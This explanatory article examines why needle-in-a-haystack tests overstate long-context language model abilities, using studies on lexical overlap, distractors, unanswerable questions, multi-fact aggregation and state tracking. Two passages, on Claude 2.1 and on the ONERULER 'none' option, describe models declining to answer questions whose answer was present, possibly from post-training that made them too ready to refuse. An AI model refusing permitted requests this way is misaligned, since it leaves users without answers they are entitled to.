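# Why needle tests can overstate what long-context language models can do

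## How a needle test works and why developers adopted it

A needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, measures whether a language model can find one planted sentence (the needle) in a long and mostly unrelated text (the haystack). The developer Greg Kamradt popularized it in November 2023. Companies had just begun to sell models that could take in hundreds of pages at a time, and there was no agreed way to check whether those models could use what was on the pages. The needle test gave a quick answer, so developers soon adopted it. Many models now get perfect or nearly perfect scores, but some of them still do poorly at answering questions from many documents, ranking passages, citing sources or combining facts from a whole book.

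### Windows, training and perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, the smallest building blocks they process, such as part of a word (Gartenberg, 2024, *What is a long context window?*). The context window is the longest input, counted in tokens, that a model accepts at once. English needs somewhat more than one token per word. In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens (usually written 128K), sixteen times that of the earlier GPT-4 in ChatGPT. *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, a news report from the time by The Decoder, equates 128,000 tokens with about 100,000 words, or 300 book pages. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to TrustList's product listing *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

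A long context window only guarantees that the model will accept the text. Whether the model can use a fact from page 140 depends largely on its training, which happens in stages. Developers first produce a base model, trained only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and may continue a question with more questions. Developers who want a longer window can then put the base model through continued pretraining, which is more text prediction on long documents. Later, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The data recipe is the choice of texts for any of these stages, meaning their sources, lengths, proportions and total amount.

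Developers who stretch the window of a base model need some way to tell a good recipe from a bad one, and before needle tests they mostly used perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Lower is better, and 1 is the minimum. Take a four-token text on which the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, the fourth root of 256 is 4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

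Anyone can compute perplexity for any model on any text without writing questions or grading answers. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, and in a long input most of them can be predicted from a sentence or two of nearby text. Suppose that 100 tokens in a 100,000-token document depend on a fact stated far back, and that a model that fails to use the fact gives each of them a probability of 0.05 where a better model gives 0.5. The average log-probability drops by 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.0023, and perplexity rises by less than a quarter of one percent, which would be easy to miss. Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in practice. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, they compared data recipes that gave similar loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out text and found that the resulting models could differ substantially at retrieving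 a specific fact.

### Kamradt's test, step by step

In July 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that language models handle information at the beginning and end of a long input well but tend to overlook the middle. According to The Decoder, Kamradt wanted to know whether GPT-4 Turbo had the same weakness.

He used essays by Paul Graham, who writes mostly about startups, as filler. His needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day." He cut the essays to a chosen length, inserted the needle at a chosen depth (0% is the top of the document, 100% the bottom), and gave the model the full text and the question "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" He repeated this for a grid of lengths and depths. The code he released, *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), automates this process, and anyone can swap in another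 needle, question or filler.

A separate instance of GPT-4 graded the answers. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a later implementation in a public library of model tests, keeps Kamradt's rubric, which gives 10 for a completely accurate answer, 7 for one with minor omissions, 5 and 3 for progressively less accurate answers, and 1 for an answer unrelated to the needle. In this version the grader gets only the question about the needle, not the long text, so its ability to handle long inputs doesn't affect the result.

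Kamradt plotted the scores in a chart, which probably did as much to make the test famous as the test itself. Each column is a context length, and each row is the needle's depth in the context. Cells are green where the model found the needle and red where it missed, so a model that never misses produces a solid green rectangle.

His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, include two of these charts. The GPT-4 Turbo chart, from 8 November 2023, covers 15 lengths and 15 depths, or 225 cells, with inputs of up to 128K tokens. Kamradt ran the longer inputs twice, which seems to explain why some cells show figures such as 55% (the average of a 10 and a 1) or 85% (a 10 and a 7). Each cell therefore reflects only one or two prompts. The model's recall weakened in long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. The Decoder reports that this weakening began at about 73,000 tokens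 and that the model found a needle placed at the very beginning, whatever the input's length.

The second chart, from 21 November, is for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a 200K window. It covers 35 lengths and 35 depths, and accuracy fell steadily as the input grew. This time Kamradt bunched the depths toward the two ends of the document, in steps of under one percentage point near the edges and about seven in the middle. Only 9 of the 35 depths lie between 20% and 80%. An average over all the cells would therefore give extra weight to the top and bottom of the text, where Liu and colleagues had found that models performed best.

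Both results turned out to depend on details of the set-up. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, which Willison (2023) linked to on 6 December, argued that Claude could locate the sandwich sentence but often declined to answer because the sentence looked out of place. When Anthropic asked about a line that belongs to one of Graham's essays, Claude answered correctly wherever that essay was placed in the 200K window. Anthropic then reran Kamradt's question, but started Claude's reply for it with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The score rose from 27% to 98%. Anthropic was defending its own product, but such a large gain from adding nine words to the prompt for the same model is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude couldn't find the sentence.

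Something similar happened with GPT-4 Turbo. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reran the test only on the weak region, using seven lengths from 60K to 120K and seven depths from 20% to 80%. All 49 prompts succeeded. When the user left out the needle as a control, the model replied that it couldn't find the information, so it wasn't guessing. The user suspected that earlier testers had used software libraries that altered the prompt, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. Chance may also have played a part, since there were so few prompts per cell. A red cell can come from the wording of a prompt as well as from a failure to retrieve the needle.

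### What a score of 90 can hide

A needle test might use ten lengths, from 10K to 100K tokens in steps of 10K, and ten depths, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. One prompt for each pair makes 100 prompts, or about 5.5 million input tokens in total. In the prompt with a length of 70K and a depth of 45%, the needle comes after roughly 31,500 tokens of essays.

Suppose two models each find 90 of the 100 needles. Model A misses one at every length, at a different depth each time. Model B finds every needle up to 90K tokens and misses all ten at 100K. Someone who works with 60K-token contracts should prefer B, which never failed at that length. Someone whose inputs run to 100K tokens can't use B, while A would still succeed about nine times in ten. This difference is visible in the two models' charts but not in their shared score of 90.

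The average also depends on which context lengths the tester picks. If the tester drops the 100K column, A stays at 90% and B rises to 100%. If the tester instead adds five longer columns and both models score the same there as at 100K, A stays at 90% and B falls to 60%. A score at one stated length is therefore easier to interpret.

A model that finds every needle in the grid could still miss some in other prompts. If it misses a share m of needles and the prompts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5%, the usual statistical convention, gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect run. That rate is about 3% for 100 prompts and about 26% for the ten prompts at the longest length. The true uncertainty is larger because the prompts all share one needle and one author's essays, so they aren't really independent.

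### Why the test spread

When windows jumped to 128K tokens, the existing tests were too short to fill them. The documents in ZeroSCROLLS, a well-known collection of reading tasks, were typically 6,000 to 12,000 tokens long, and the longest was about 33,000. For this reason, Fu and colleagues decided against using it and two similar collections. A needle test can be any length because the tester can always add more filler. According to Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, the industry had no standard way to measure how well a model uses its window until Kamradt's chart became a "necessary (if insufficient) benchmark".

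Needle tests also appealed to developers because they let a tester control where the answer appears. In a natural document the answer is wherever the writer put it, so testing whether depth matters means hunting for suitable questions. With a planted needle, the tester can move one sentence and keep everything else fixed, so any change in the result is almost entirely due to depth. The tests can also be scored without human readers. Kamradt used a model as the judge, and many later versions check whether the expected string appears in the output.

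Needle tests also suited developers of base models. Most long-input benchmarks assume a model that follows instructions, but a needle prompt can end with the opening words of the planted sentence and leave the model to continue the text, as base models are trained to do. Continued pretraining produces base models, so its developers could compare recipes without first fine-tuning each candidate. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *HELMET* that these developers otherwise had only perplexity to rely on. Fu and colleagues made passing the needle test at 128K tokens the stated objective of their data recipe.

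HELMET is a benchmark from Princeton and Intel that covers seven kinds of long-input task. Its paper tallies what twelve model reports from this period published about long inputs. The first eight rows below are models from companies, and the last four are research projects on lengthening the window. Xiong et al. extended the Llama models through large-scale continued pretraining, Chen et al. and Peng et al. worked on helping models handle positions beyond those seen in training, and Fu et al. worked on data.

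| Model or project | Synthetic test | Perplexity | Other long-input tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | yes | yes | learning a task from many examples in the input |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | yes | no | none |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | yes | no | none |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | yes | no | questions on novels (∞Bench); three ZeroSCROLLS tasks |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | yes | no | two ZeroSCROLLS tasks |
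| Jamba 1.5 (AI21) | yes | no | questions on novels (∞Bench) |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | yes | no | none |
| Command R (Cohere) | yes | no | answering from retrieved documents |
| Xiong and colleagues | no | no | all of ZeroSCROLLS |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | none |
| Peng and colleagues | yes | yes | none |
| Fu and colleagues | yes | yes | questions on novels (∞Bench) |

Developers reported a synthetic test for eleven of the twelve models, and for five they reported nothing beyond synthetic tests and perplexity. Only Cohere reported a test of answering from retrieved documents, which is among the most common uses of a long window. The "synthetic" column covers all artificial retrieval tasks, such as looking up one key in a long list, and Kamradt's version is the best-known of these. Yen and colleagues chose the twelve models themselves while arguing for a new benchmark, and developers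 may have run tests they didn't publish. Still, a buyer comparing these models in 2024 would have found hardly any test they had in common except a synthetic one.

Scores on this common test soon reached the maximum. When Yen and colleagues gave six well-known models a needle test at 128K tokens, five scored 100. Such scores now appear in product literature. Google Cloud's documentation page *Long context* cites "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" along with the million-token window as a reason to build new kinds of application. *Context Rot*, a report from Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has a stake in the matter, describes how people often infer from a near-perfect needle score that a model performs evenly across all long-input tasks.

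A perfect score is direct evidence only that the model rarely fails with this kind of needle, in this kind of filler, at the lengths tested. It is much less clear whether the same model will find a passage when dozens of others resemble it, or do well on tasks where no single sentence holds the answer. It is also much less clear whether a developer who picks a data recipe by its needle score has picked the better recipe.

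## Why a planted sentence is easy to find

Kamradt's question repeats much of the needle's wording. The rest of the text is about something else, the answer is certain to be there, and the grader looks only at the reply. Searching real documents is seldom this easy. A lawyer looking for a clause in a long contract may not know how the drafters phrased it, and the clause may not exist. In 2025 and 2026, researchers removed these conveniences from the test and measured how far the scores fell.

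### Shared words

Kamradt's question and his needle both contain the phrase "thing to do in San Francisco", so an ordinary text search would find the needle. Language models can find it in a similar way through attention. Before a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the token it produces. Passages that repeat the question's words tend to get large weights, even when they are far back in the input.

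Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, built a needle test in which the question shares few words with the needle. In one needle, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state around Dresden, which adds another step. By their measure, about 90% of the words in the standard needle question also appear in the needle, against about 7% for NoLiMa. They hid the needles at 26 depths in text assembled from books, after screening out passages that might suggest a different answer. This gave them 7,540 prompts at each context length.

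Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128K tokens. Most did well on inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4o got 99% right. At 32K tokens, a quarter of its window, GPT-4o got 70%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97% to 43%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 88% to 30%. Eleven of the 13 lost more than half of their short-input accuracy. The inference from opera house to Dresden is the same at any length, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. They attribute it to attention, which must locate the needle in more and more text without repeated words to match.

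The same researchers note that newer models, including GPT-4.1, improved on these scores but still did worse as inputs got longer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reran some of the needles on later models, with inputs of 10,000 to a million characters (a million is roughly 240,000 tokens). In each needle, a character is vegan or lactose intolerant. The direct question is who can't eat fish or drink milk, and the indirect question is who can't eat brandade, a dish of salt cod, or drink a cappuccino. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16, from four needle wordings at four depths.

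| Model | Direct, 10K characters | Direct, 100K | Direct, 1M | Indirect, 10K characters | Indirect, 100K | Indirect, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5 hardly declined. Gemini 3 Flash missed some indirect questions, but no more of them in long inputs than in short ones, so it probably had trouble with the inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't take in a million characters, and by 700,000 its score had fallen from 16 to 9 on the direct questions and from 14 to 8 on the indirect ones.

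The row for Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful for judging needle tests. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a paper by Google researchers, reports that this model answers simple factual needle questions very accurately wherever the fact sits, even when the document nearly fills the window. It also got all 16 direct questions right at a million characters. On the indirect questions, its score fell from 16 in the short input to 6 at a million characters. It evidently knew what brandade was, since it made no mistakes in the short input. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but the drop is very large.

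### Passages that resemble the answer

Graham's essays contain no competing suggestions for a day out in San Francisco, but a company's files may hold ten versions of the same policy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how such competing text affects accuracy. They took questions from four public question-answering collections. For each question, they surrounded the one passage containing the answer with other passages until the input reached a fixed length. Some of these were filler, either a repeated string of sentences such as "The grass is green" or random extracts from Wikipedia. The others were distractors, which resemble the sought passage but don't answer the question. The researchers found distractors through a keyword search of Wikipedia and used GPT-4o mini to remove any that revealed the answer. They then raised the share of distractors from 0% to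 100% without changing the length.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The filler here is the repeated sentences.

| Share of distractors | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
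| 40% | 85.0 | 75.0 | 66.0 |
| 100% | 82.5 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

Each figure rests on 200 questions, so it could be off by four to seven points from chance alone. The main pattern is much larger than that. Making the input 32 times longer cost the model two points when all the added text was filler. Replacing the filler with distractors at 4K tokens cost 6.5 points. Doing both cost 27 points, far more than the two losses added together. A needle test varies the length and leaves the haystack harmless, so it measures something close to the top row. (Graham's essays are real prose, which makes random Wikipedia extracts a closer match than repeated sentences. With those as filler the model scored 82.5% at 128K.)

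The paper's title refers to how early the damage comes. At 128K tokens, 58% of the total loss in performance had happened by the time distractors made up 10% of the surrounding text. If each distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. The title's image of a single drop exaggerates a little, because the passages are 100–150 tokens long, so 10% of a 128K input is about a hundred misleading passages. The first ten or so lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 1.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B was more fragile, and about ten distractors lowered its score on a set of trivia questions from 81% to 63%.

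Gao and colleagues trace the shape of the curve to attention. Let p be the share of distractors. The weight that lands on the answer passage is then approximately

weight = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

where a is the pull that the surrounding text would exert if all of it were filler, b is the pull if all of it were distractors, and c covers the question and instructions. Attention weights depend exponentially on how relevant the model scores each token, so a modest difference in relevance scores makes b very much larger than a. The researchers measured the scores inside Llama 3.1 8B, in the small set of components that do most of the looking up, and found that a distractor token pulled about 340 times as hard as a filler token on average. With 10% distractors, the filler contributes 0.9 units of pull and the distractors 0.1 × 340 = 34, or 97% of the total. Most of the remaining filler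 could turn into distractors without changing the picture much.

This explains why the curve bends early, but it predicts a steeper fall than the one in the table. If a and b are large, the formula gives the answer passage less than a quarter of its starting weight at 1% distractors, but the model's accuracy had barely changed by then. Models can apparently answer correctly while giving the right passage much less attention than they would in an input without distractors.

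Removing distractors afterwards seems to have helped mainly by shortening the input. In one run, the researchers started with 131K tokens, 80% of them distractors, and removed distractors in steps until 27K tokens remained. In a parallel run, they started with 20% distractors and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both runs until the input was down to 47K tokens. The gains differed only at the last step, when distractors made up 3% of the surrounding text in the first run and 97% in the second.

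All four models in the study are open-weight. The largest and most recent, Qwen3-Next 80B, showed the same early drop at 128K tokens. Gao and colleagues didn't test the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the size of the effect is less certain there. However, Chroma's *Context Rot* report had already found in 2025 that distractors do more harm as inputs grow.

### Questions that may have no answer

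Asking for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco implies that the text names one, so a model with only a faint trace of the needle can still guess correctly. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tests a prompt that removes this implication. Its benchmark, ONERULER, adapts RULER, a set of synthetic tasks in English, to 26 languages. The needle states a "special magic number" for some word, the haystack is a book, and the question asks for the number. The prompt then adds, "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." In the basic version of the task the number is always there, so the extra sentence doesn't change the correct answer.

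Kim and colleagues tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, in English with and without the option of answering "none", and found that its scores differed by up to 36 percentage points. On long inputs, models made errors much more often when they had this option, and many of those errors were answers of "none" when the needle was present. Earlier reports on similar models had shown near-perfect results on this task.

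The models may often have found the needle with low confidence, and the ordinary prompt may have pushed them to answer anyway. Or post-training may have made them too ready to decline, much as Anthropic said of Claude 2.1 and the sandwich sentence. Either would matter to users, because people who search long documents often don't know whether what they want is there.

The benchmark also shows how much the usual results depend on English. Kim and colleagues averaged single-needle scores across models and found a gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest of 11 points at 8K tokens and 34 points at 128K. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and, in English only, DeepSeek-R1. All seven models are now well behind the leading ones.

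More recent models still struggle to tell a missing answer from one they have overlooked. Banerjee and colleagues gave five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, inputs made from 11 research papers and asked questions about one of the papers. The inputs were short, with a median of about 32,000 characters. The paper contained the answers to 38 of the 50 questions, but each model replied "Unanswerable" to between five and seven of these. The paper did not answer the other 12, and each model said so at the start of its reply for only two to six of them. The groups are small, and these questions are harder than asking for a magic number. Still, a standard needle test can't detect a model's failure to recognize that an answer is missing, because the test always includes the needle.

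### Finding the evidence and using it

A needle test scores only the model's reply. A wrong reply might mean that the model never found the needle or that it found the needle but misunderstood it, and a right reply might be a guess. Two studies from 2026 try to score finding and understanding separately.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, wrote 483 questions about a collection of 160,280 documents, or 326 million tokens. Each question depends on one or more specific documents. For every question, software pulled out the other documents closest in meaning, and a language model confirmed that they didn't support the answer. Such a document might describe the right event in the wrong year. To test whether a system could find the needed documents, the researchers checked for them in the ten it ranked as most relevant. To test how well it used them, they had the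 model Grok 4 grade its full answers from 0 to 5.

When the strongest search program searched 64K tokens of text, it listed every required document for 80% of the questions that needed several. When it searched all 326 million tokens, it did so for 30%. Lin and colleagues conclude that systems with near-perfect needle scores get much worse at finding evidence when similar documents surround it. Their results support this only for search programs, which don't take needle tests. For language models that read the whole text, they report only the grades for answers. Gemini 3 Pro's grade fell from 3.55 with 64K tokens to 3.28 with a million, and Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 3.45 to 3.01.

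Gemini 3 Pro was already 1.45 points below a perfect grade at 64K tokens, and about sixteen times as much text lowered its grade by only another 0.27. Length alone evidently isn't the main difficulty with these questions. The study adds length and rival documents at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributes to the further decline. Gao and colleagues' tables are better evidence on that point, though they come from weaker models.

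Banerjee and colleagues scored both steps on the same language models. They numbered the lines of the input and required the models to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one experiment, they asked 50 questions about news stories, and each question required two to four facts from different articles. The input held all the necessary articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it answered correctly and cited every necessary line for only 28%. The two figures were 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model tested on 200 questions, scored 88.5% and 30%.

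The 28% figure may understate how often GPT-5 found the evidence. A model may have relied on a line that the annotators didn't list, since news articles repeat one another, or it may have used a line without citing it. An inability to cite two lines at once is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because each model cited each needle more than 95% of the time when the researchers planted a pair in a book. So at least some of the gap probably exists because it is harder to collect a full set of facts from ordinary writing than to find planted needles.

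The same study suggests that some correct answers on needle tests come from general knowledge rather than the text. In the paired test, one needle said that a character was lactose intolerant and the other that a cappuccino contains steamed milk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the second needle only 21% of the time, perhaps because it had already learned in training what a cappuccino contains. Banerjee and colleagues then replaced the second needle with a false statement, such as that people brew black coffee in whole milk, and asked for answers based only on the text. Average accuracy across the models fell from 76% to 69%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 16 points.

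The study's title calls retrieval the bottleneck, but this refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), not to a model's ability to find things in its own input. In RAG, a separate search program chooses passages and the model reads only those. The program's top ten passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for just 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions from ten such passages, compared with 86% from the long input. The comparison favors the long input, because the researchers guaranteed that it contained every necessary article, while the search program had to look through all 609 articles in the collection.

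Models do much better on the ability that needle tests are meant to measure. In one test, two related facts were scattered among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. One gave a company's product and the other its home city, and models had to name the product of a company based in that city. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every length up to a million characters. So the best models have come close to solving the retrieval of isolated, plainly worded facts. The evidence that they can reliably gather everything relevant from text full of similar material is much weaker.

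### When every model scores 100

A test reaches saturation when most models score near the maximum and it no longer tells them apart. Even a perfect run leaves room for some misses, as the grid of 100 prompts showed, and a shortcut gives the largest plausible miss rate for any number of prompts. With a miss rate of m and n prompts, taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n · ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

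For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as about 3/n. That is 1.3% for a chart with 225 cells and one prompt in each, and 6% for the 50 prompts per language and length in ONERULER. For Banerjee and colleagues' 16 prompts, it is 17% by the exact formula and 19% by the 3/n approximation.

Differences of this size matter in practice. Suppose one model misses one needle in a thousand and another misses one in fifty. On a 50-prompt test, the first gets a perfect score 95% of the time and the second 36% of the time, so they tie at 100 in about a third of comparisons. If a piece of work requires looking up 50 facts in a long file, the models have the same 95% and 36% chances of finishing without a miss. The first model is far more dependable, but the test will often fail to show it.

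Testers could add more prompts, but that gets expensive. To show that a model misses fewer than one needle in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. At 128K tokens each, that is 384 million tokens of input.

Harder questions separate models with much less testing. At a million characters, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered all 16 direct questions correctly, so those results can't rank them. On the indirect questions, GPT-5 scored 15 of 16 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6. If the models were equally good and the prompts independent, a gap at least that wide would occur only about once in 500 comparisons.

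## Tasks that one passage cannot answer

A model that misses one needle in fifty will usually fail at a task that needs 50 facts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and many ordinary tasks need at least that many. Adding up a year's invoices or listing every deadline in a long contract requires nearly all the relevant passages, but a needle test checks whether the model can find one.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely, but they may not be. Suppose the model finds every fact in 98 of 100 files and none in the other two, perhaps because it handles their formatting badly. It then finds 98% of the facts and completes 98% of the jobs. If it instead misses one of the 50 facts in every file, perhaps because it always overlooks the same spot, it still finds 98% of the facts but completes no jobs. A recall rate of 98% per fact is therefore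 compatible with any success rate from 0% to 98%.

A model may also recall each fact less reliably when it has to collect many at once. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) saw this in Yi-34B, an open-weight model with a 200K-token window, using *RULER*, a set of synthetic tests from Nvidia. The model was almost perfect at retrieving one "magic number" from a long text, but its score fell by about 15 points when they asked for eight. The drop means the model recalled each number less reliably, because RULER gives credit for each expected number in the reply, and having more chances to miss one wouldn't lower the score by itself.

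### How much of the input a question needs

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, proposed a measure called information coverage, the share of the input that a question requires. They split the input into T chunks of up to 512 tokens and had GPT-4o judge each chunk separately. For a question q and chunks c₁, …, c_T,

coverage = (1/T) · Σⱼ M(cⱼ, q)

where M is 1 if GPT-4o judges that the chunk is needed to answer the question and 0 if not. A benchmark's coverage is the average over its questions. A 128,000-token haystack has 250 chunks, and a needle that sits in one of them gives a coverage of 0.4%.

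Many benchmarks with more realistic questions also leave much of the text unused. Lee and colleagues found that tasks need 16.5% of the text in ∞Bench and 56.1% in ZeroSCROLLS. Several developers reported results on ∞Bench's questions about novels in 2024. Tasks in Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, ETHIC, need 91% of the text. In one, the model lists every character in a book or every legal reference in a set of cases. In another, it puts shuffled summaries of a text's parts back in order. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, scoring 69.1 out of 100 on listing and 54.5 on ordering. GPT-4o scored 49.5 and 39.0.

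To check whether coverage was responsible, Lee and colleagues wrote new questions about the same documents that needed only one or a few chunks. GPT-4o mini consistently did better on these, and its scores fell less as the documents got longer. The documents can't explain the gap, since they were the same for both sets of questions. But listing every character also takes a much longer answer than stating a single fact, and models often got stuck repeating themselves while writing such lists. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate trouble reading a long input from trouble writing a long output.

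When a question requires a chain of facts, GPT-4o may mark a chunk in the middle of the chain as unnecessary because it looks irrelevant on its own, which would understate the question's coverage. A question with low coverage can also be hard if the few passages it needs depend on one another.

### Following chains and counting

RULER includes one such task, variable tracking. Statements such as "VAR X1 = 12345", "VAR X2 = X1" and "VAR X3 = X2" are scattered through filler, and the model has to name every variable that equals 12345. A text search for 12345 would find only X1, so the model also has to find the statement that sets X2 to X1, then the one that sets X3 to X2, and so on. When Hsieh and colleagues lengthened the chain or added chains with other values, Yi-34B's scores dropped substantially, and it often returned variables from the wrong chain.

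RULER also has two counting tasks. In one, the model gets a long list of words and has to name the ten that occur most often. At 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's replies copied the answer to the worked example at the top of the prompt, which the model never did with short lists. An early model from Mistral sometimes answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "an", without counting.

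The table gives average scores on all 13 RULER tasks, from 500 prompts per task at each length. All these models were nearly perfect on the ordinary needle test.

| Model | 4K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |

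Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only two points, so even in 2024 these tasks weren't hard for the best model. Hsieh and colleagues call RULER a convenient check on behavior and say developers shouldn't prefer it to more realistic tests. They had no evidence that finding common words in a random list predicts how well a model summarizes.

Counting things in real language requires judging each one. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) fills the input with short texts, such as text messages that are either spam or genuine, and gives each one a date and a user ID. The model has to work out the labels itself and then say, for example, which is most common, or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. The researchers removed texts that two weaker models both mislabeled, so each judgment is easy on its own. Most models still scored below 50% at 128K tokens.

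The scoring makes long lists look somewhat harder than they are. If the true count is y and the model answers ŷ, it gets 0.75^|y − ŷ| points, so being off by one earns 0.75. Suppose 300 of 1,000 messages are spam and the model labels each message with 98% accuracy. On average it misses 6 spam messages and wrongly adds 14 genuine ones, for a count of 308, which earns 0.75⁸, or 0.10. With 100 messages and the same share of spam, the same accuracy would put the count off by about one. The model would correctly say which label is more common in both cases, so compounding errors hurt some questions about a whole text far more than others.

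Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether the models scored low because they mislabeled the texts. They printed the correct label beside every text, and four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty evidently came from picking out the relevant lines and counting them.

A second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans keep statistics by hand, and these provide the correct answers to questions such as how many minor spells the characters cast. A single episode is about 55,000 tokens long. GPT-5 scored about 59% on single episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%. Giving the models a list of spells and their levels, or of the types of dice roll, added only about three points, so they weren't failing for lack of knowledge about the game.

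### Facts that change

In all these tasks, a fact stays true once the text has stated it, but in a story, a code project or a long email thread, later passages change what earlier ones established. *StateBench* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, tests whether models can keep up with such changes, a skill known as state tracking. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary the knife just before a murder. A reader who remembers only that John had a knife will suspect the wrong person.

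The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts such problems into four types, which are easiest to understand as lines of code.

| Type of change | Example | What fixes the final value of x | Leading models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | x = 4, and x never changes | any statement about x | strong |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | the latest statement about x | strong |
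| Incremented | x = x + 5 | the last overwrite and every increment since | at chance by 10K–64K tokens |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | the path the value took through other variables | at chance by 10K–64K tokens |

Tracking an overwritten value is close to a needle test, since the model can ignore everything except the latest update. Tracking swaps requires the earlier updates too. Suppose Alice is in the studio, Bob in the lounge and Carol in the canteen. Alice and Bob trade places, and then Bob and Carol do. Carol is now in the studio, but from the last update alone a reader learns only that she traded places with Bob. To place her, the reader has to know where Bob was, which depends on where Alice started.

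The models in the last column are Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. The comparison between types is fair because the researchers derived all four versions of each item from the same sequence and kept the number of variables and the positions of the changes the same. Neither factor can therefore explain why the models did well on overwriting and failed on swapping.

The researchers also measured the share of steps at which a different value could change the final answer, a measure similar to information coverage. The median was 8% for items whose values were written once or overwritten, and about 75% for items whose values were incremented or swapped. They took the same measurement on Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding. Many functions were near the bottom of the scale and many near the top, so real programs contain both kinds of problem.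 A model that only looks up the latest update would get some of these functions right and fail badly on others.

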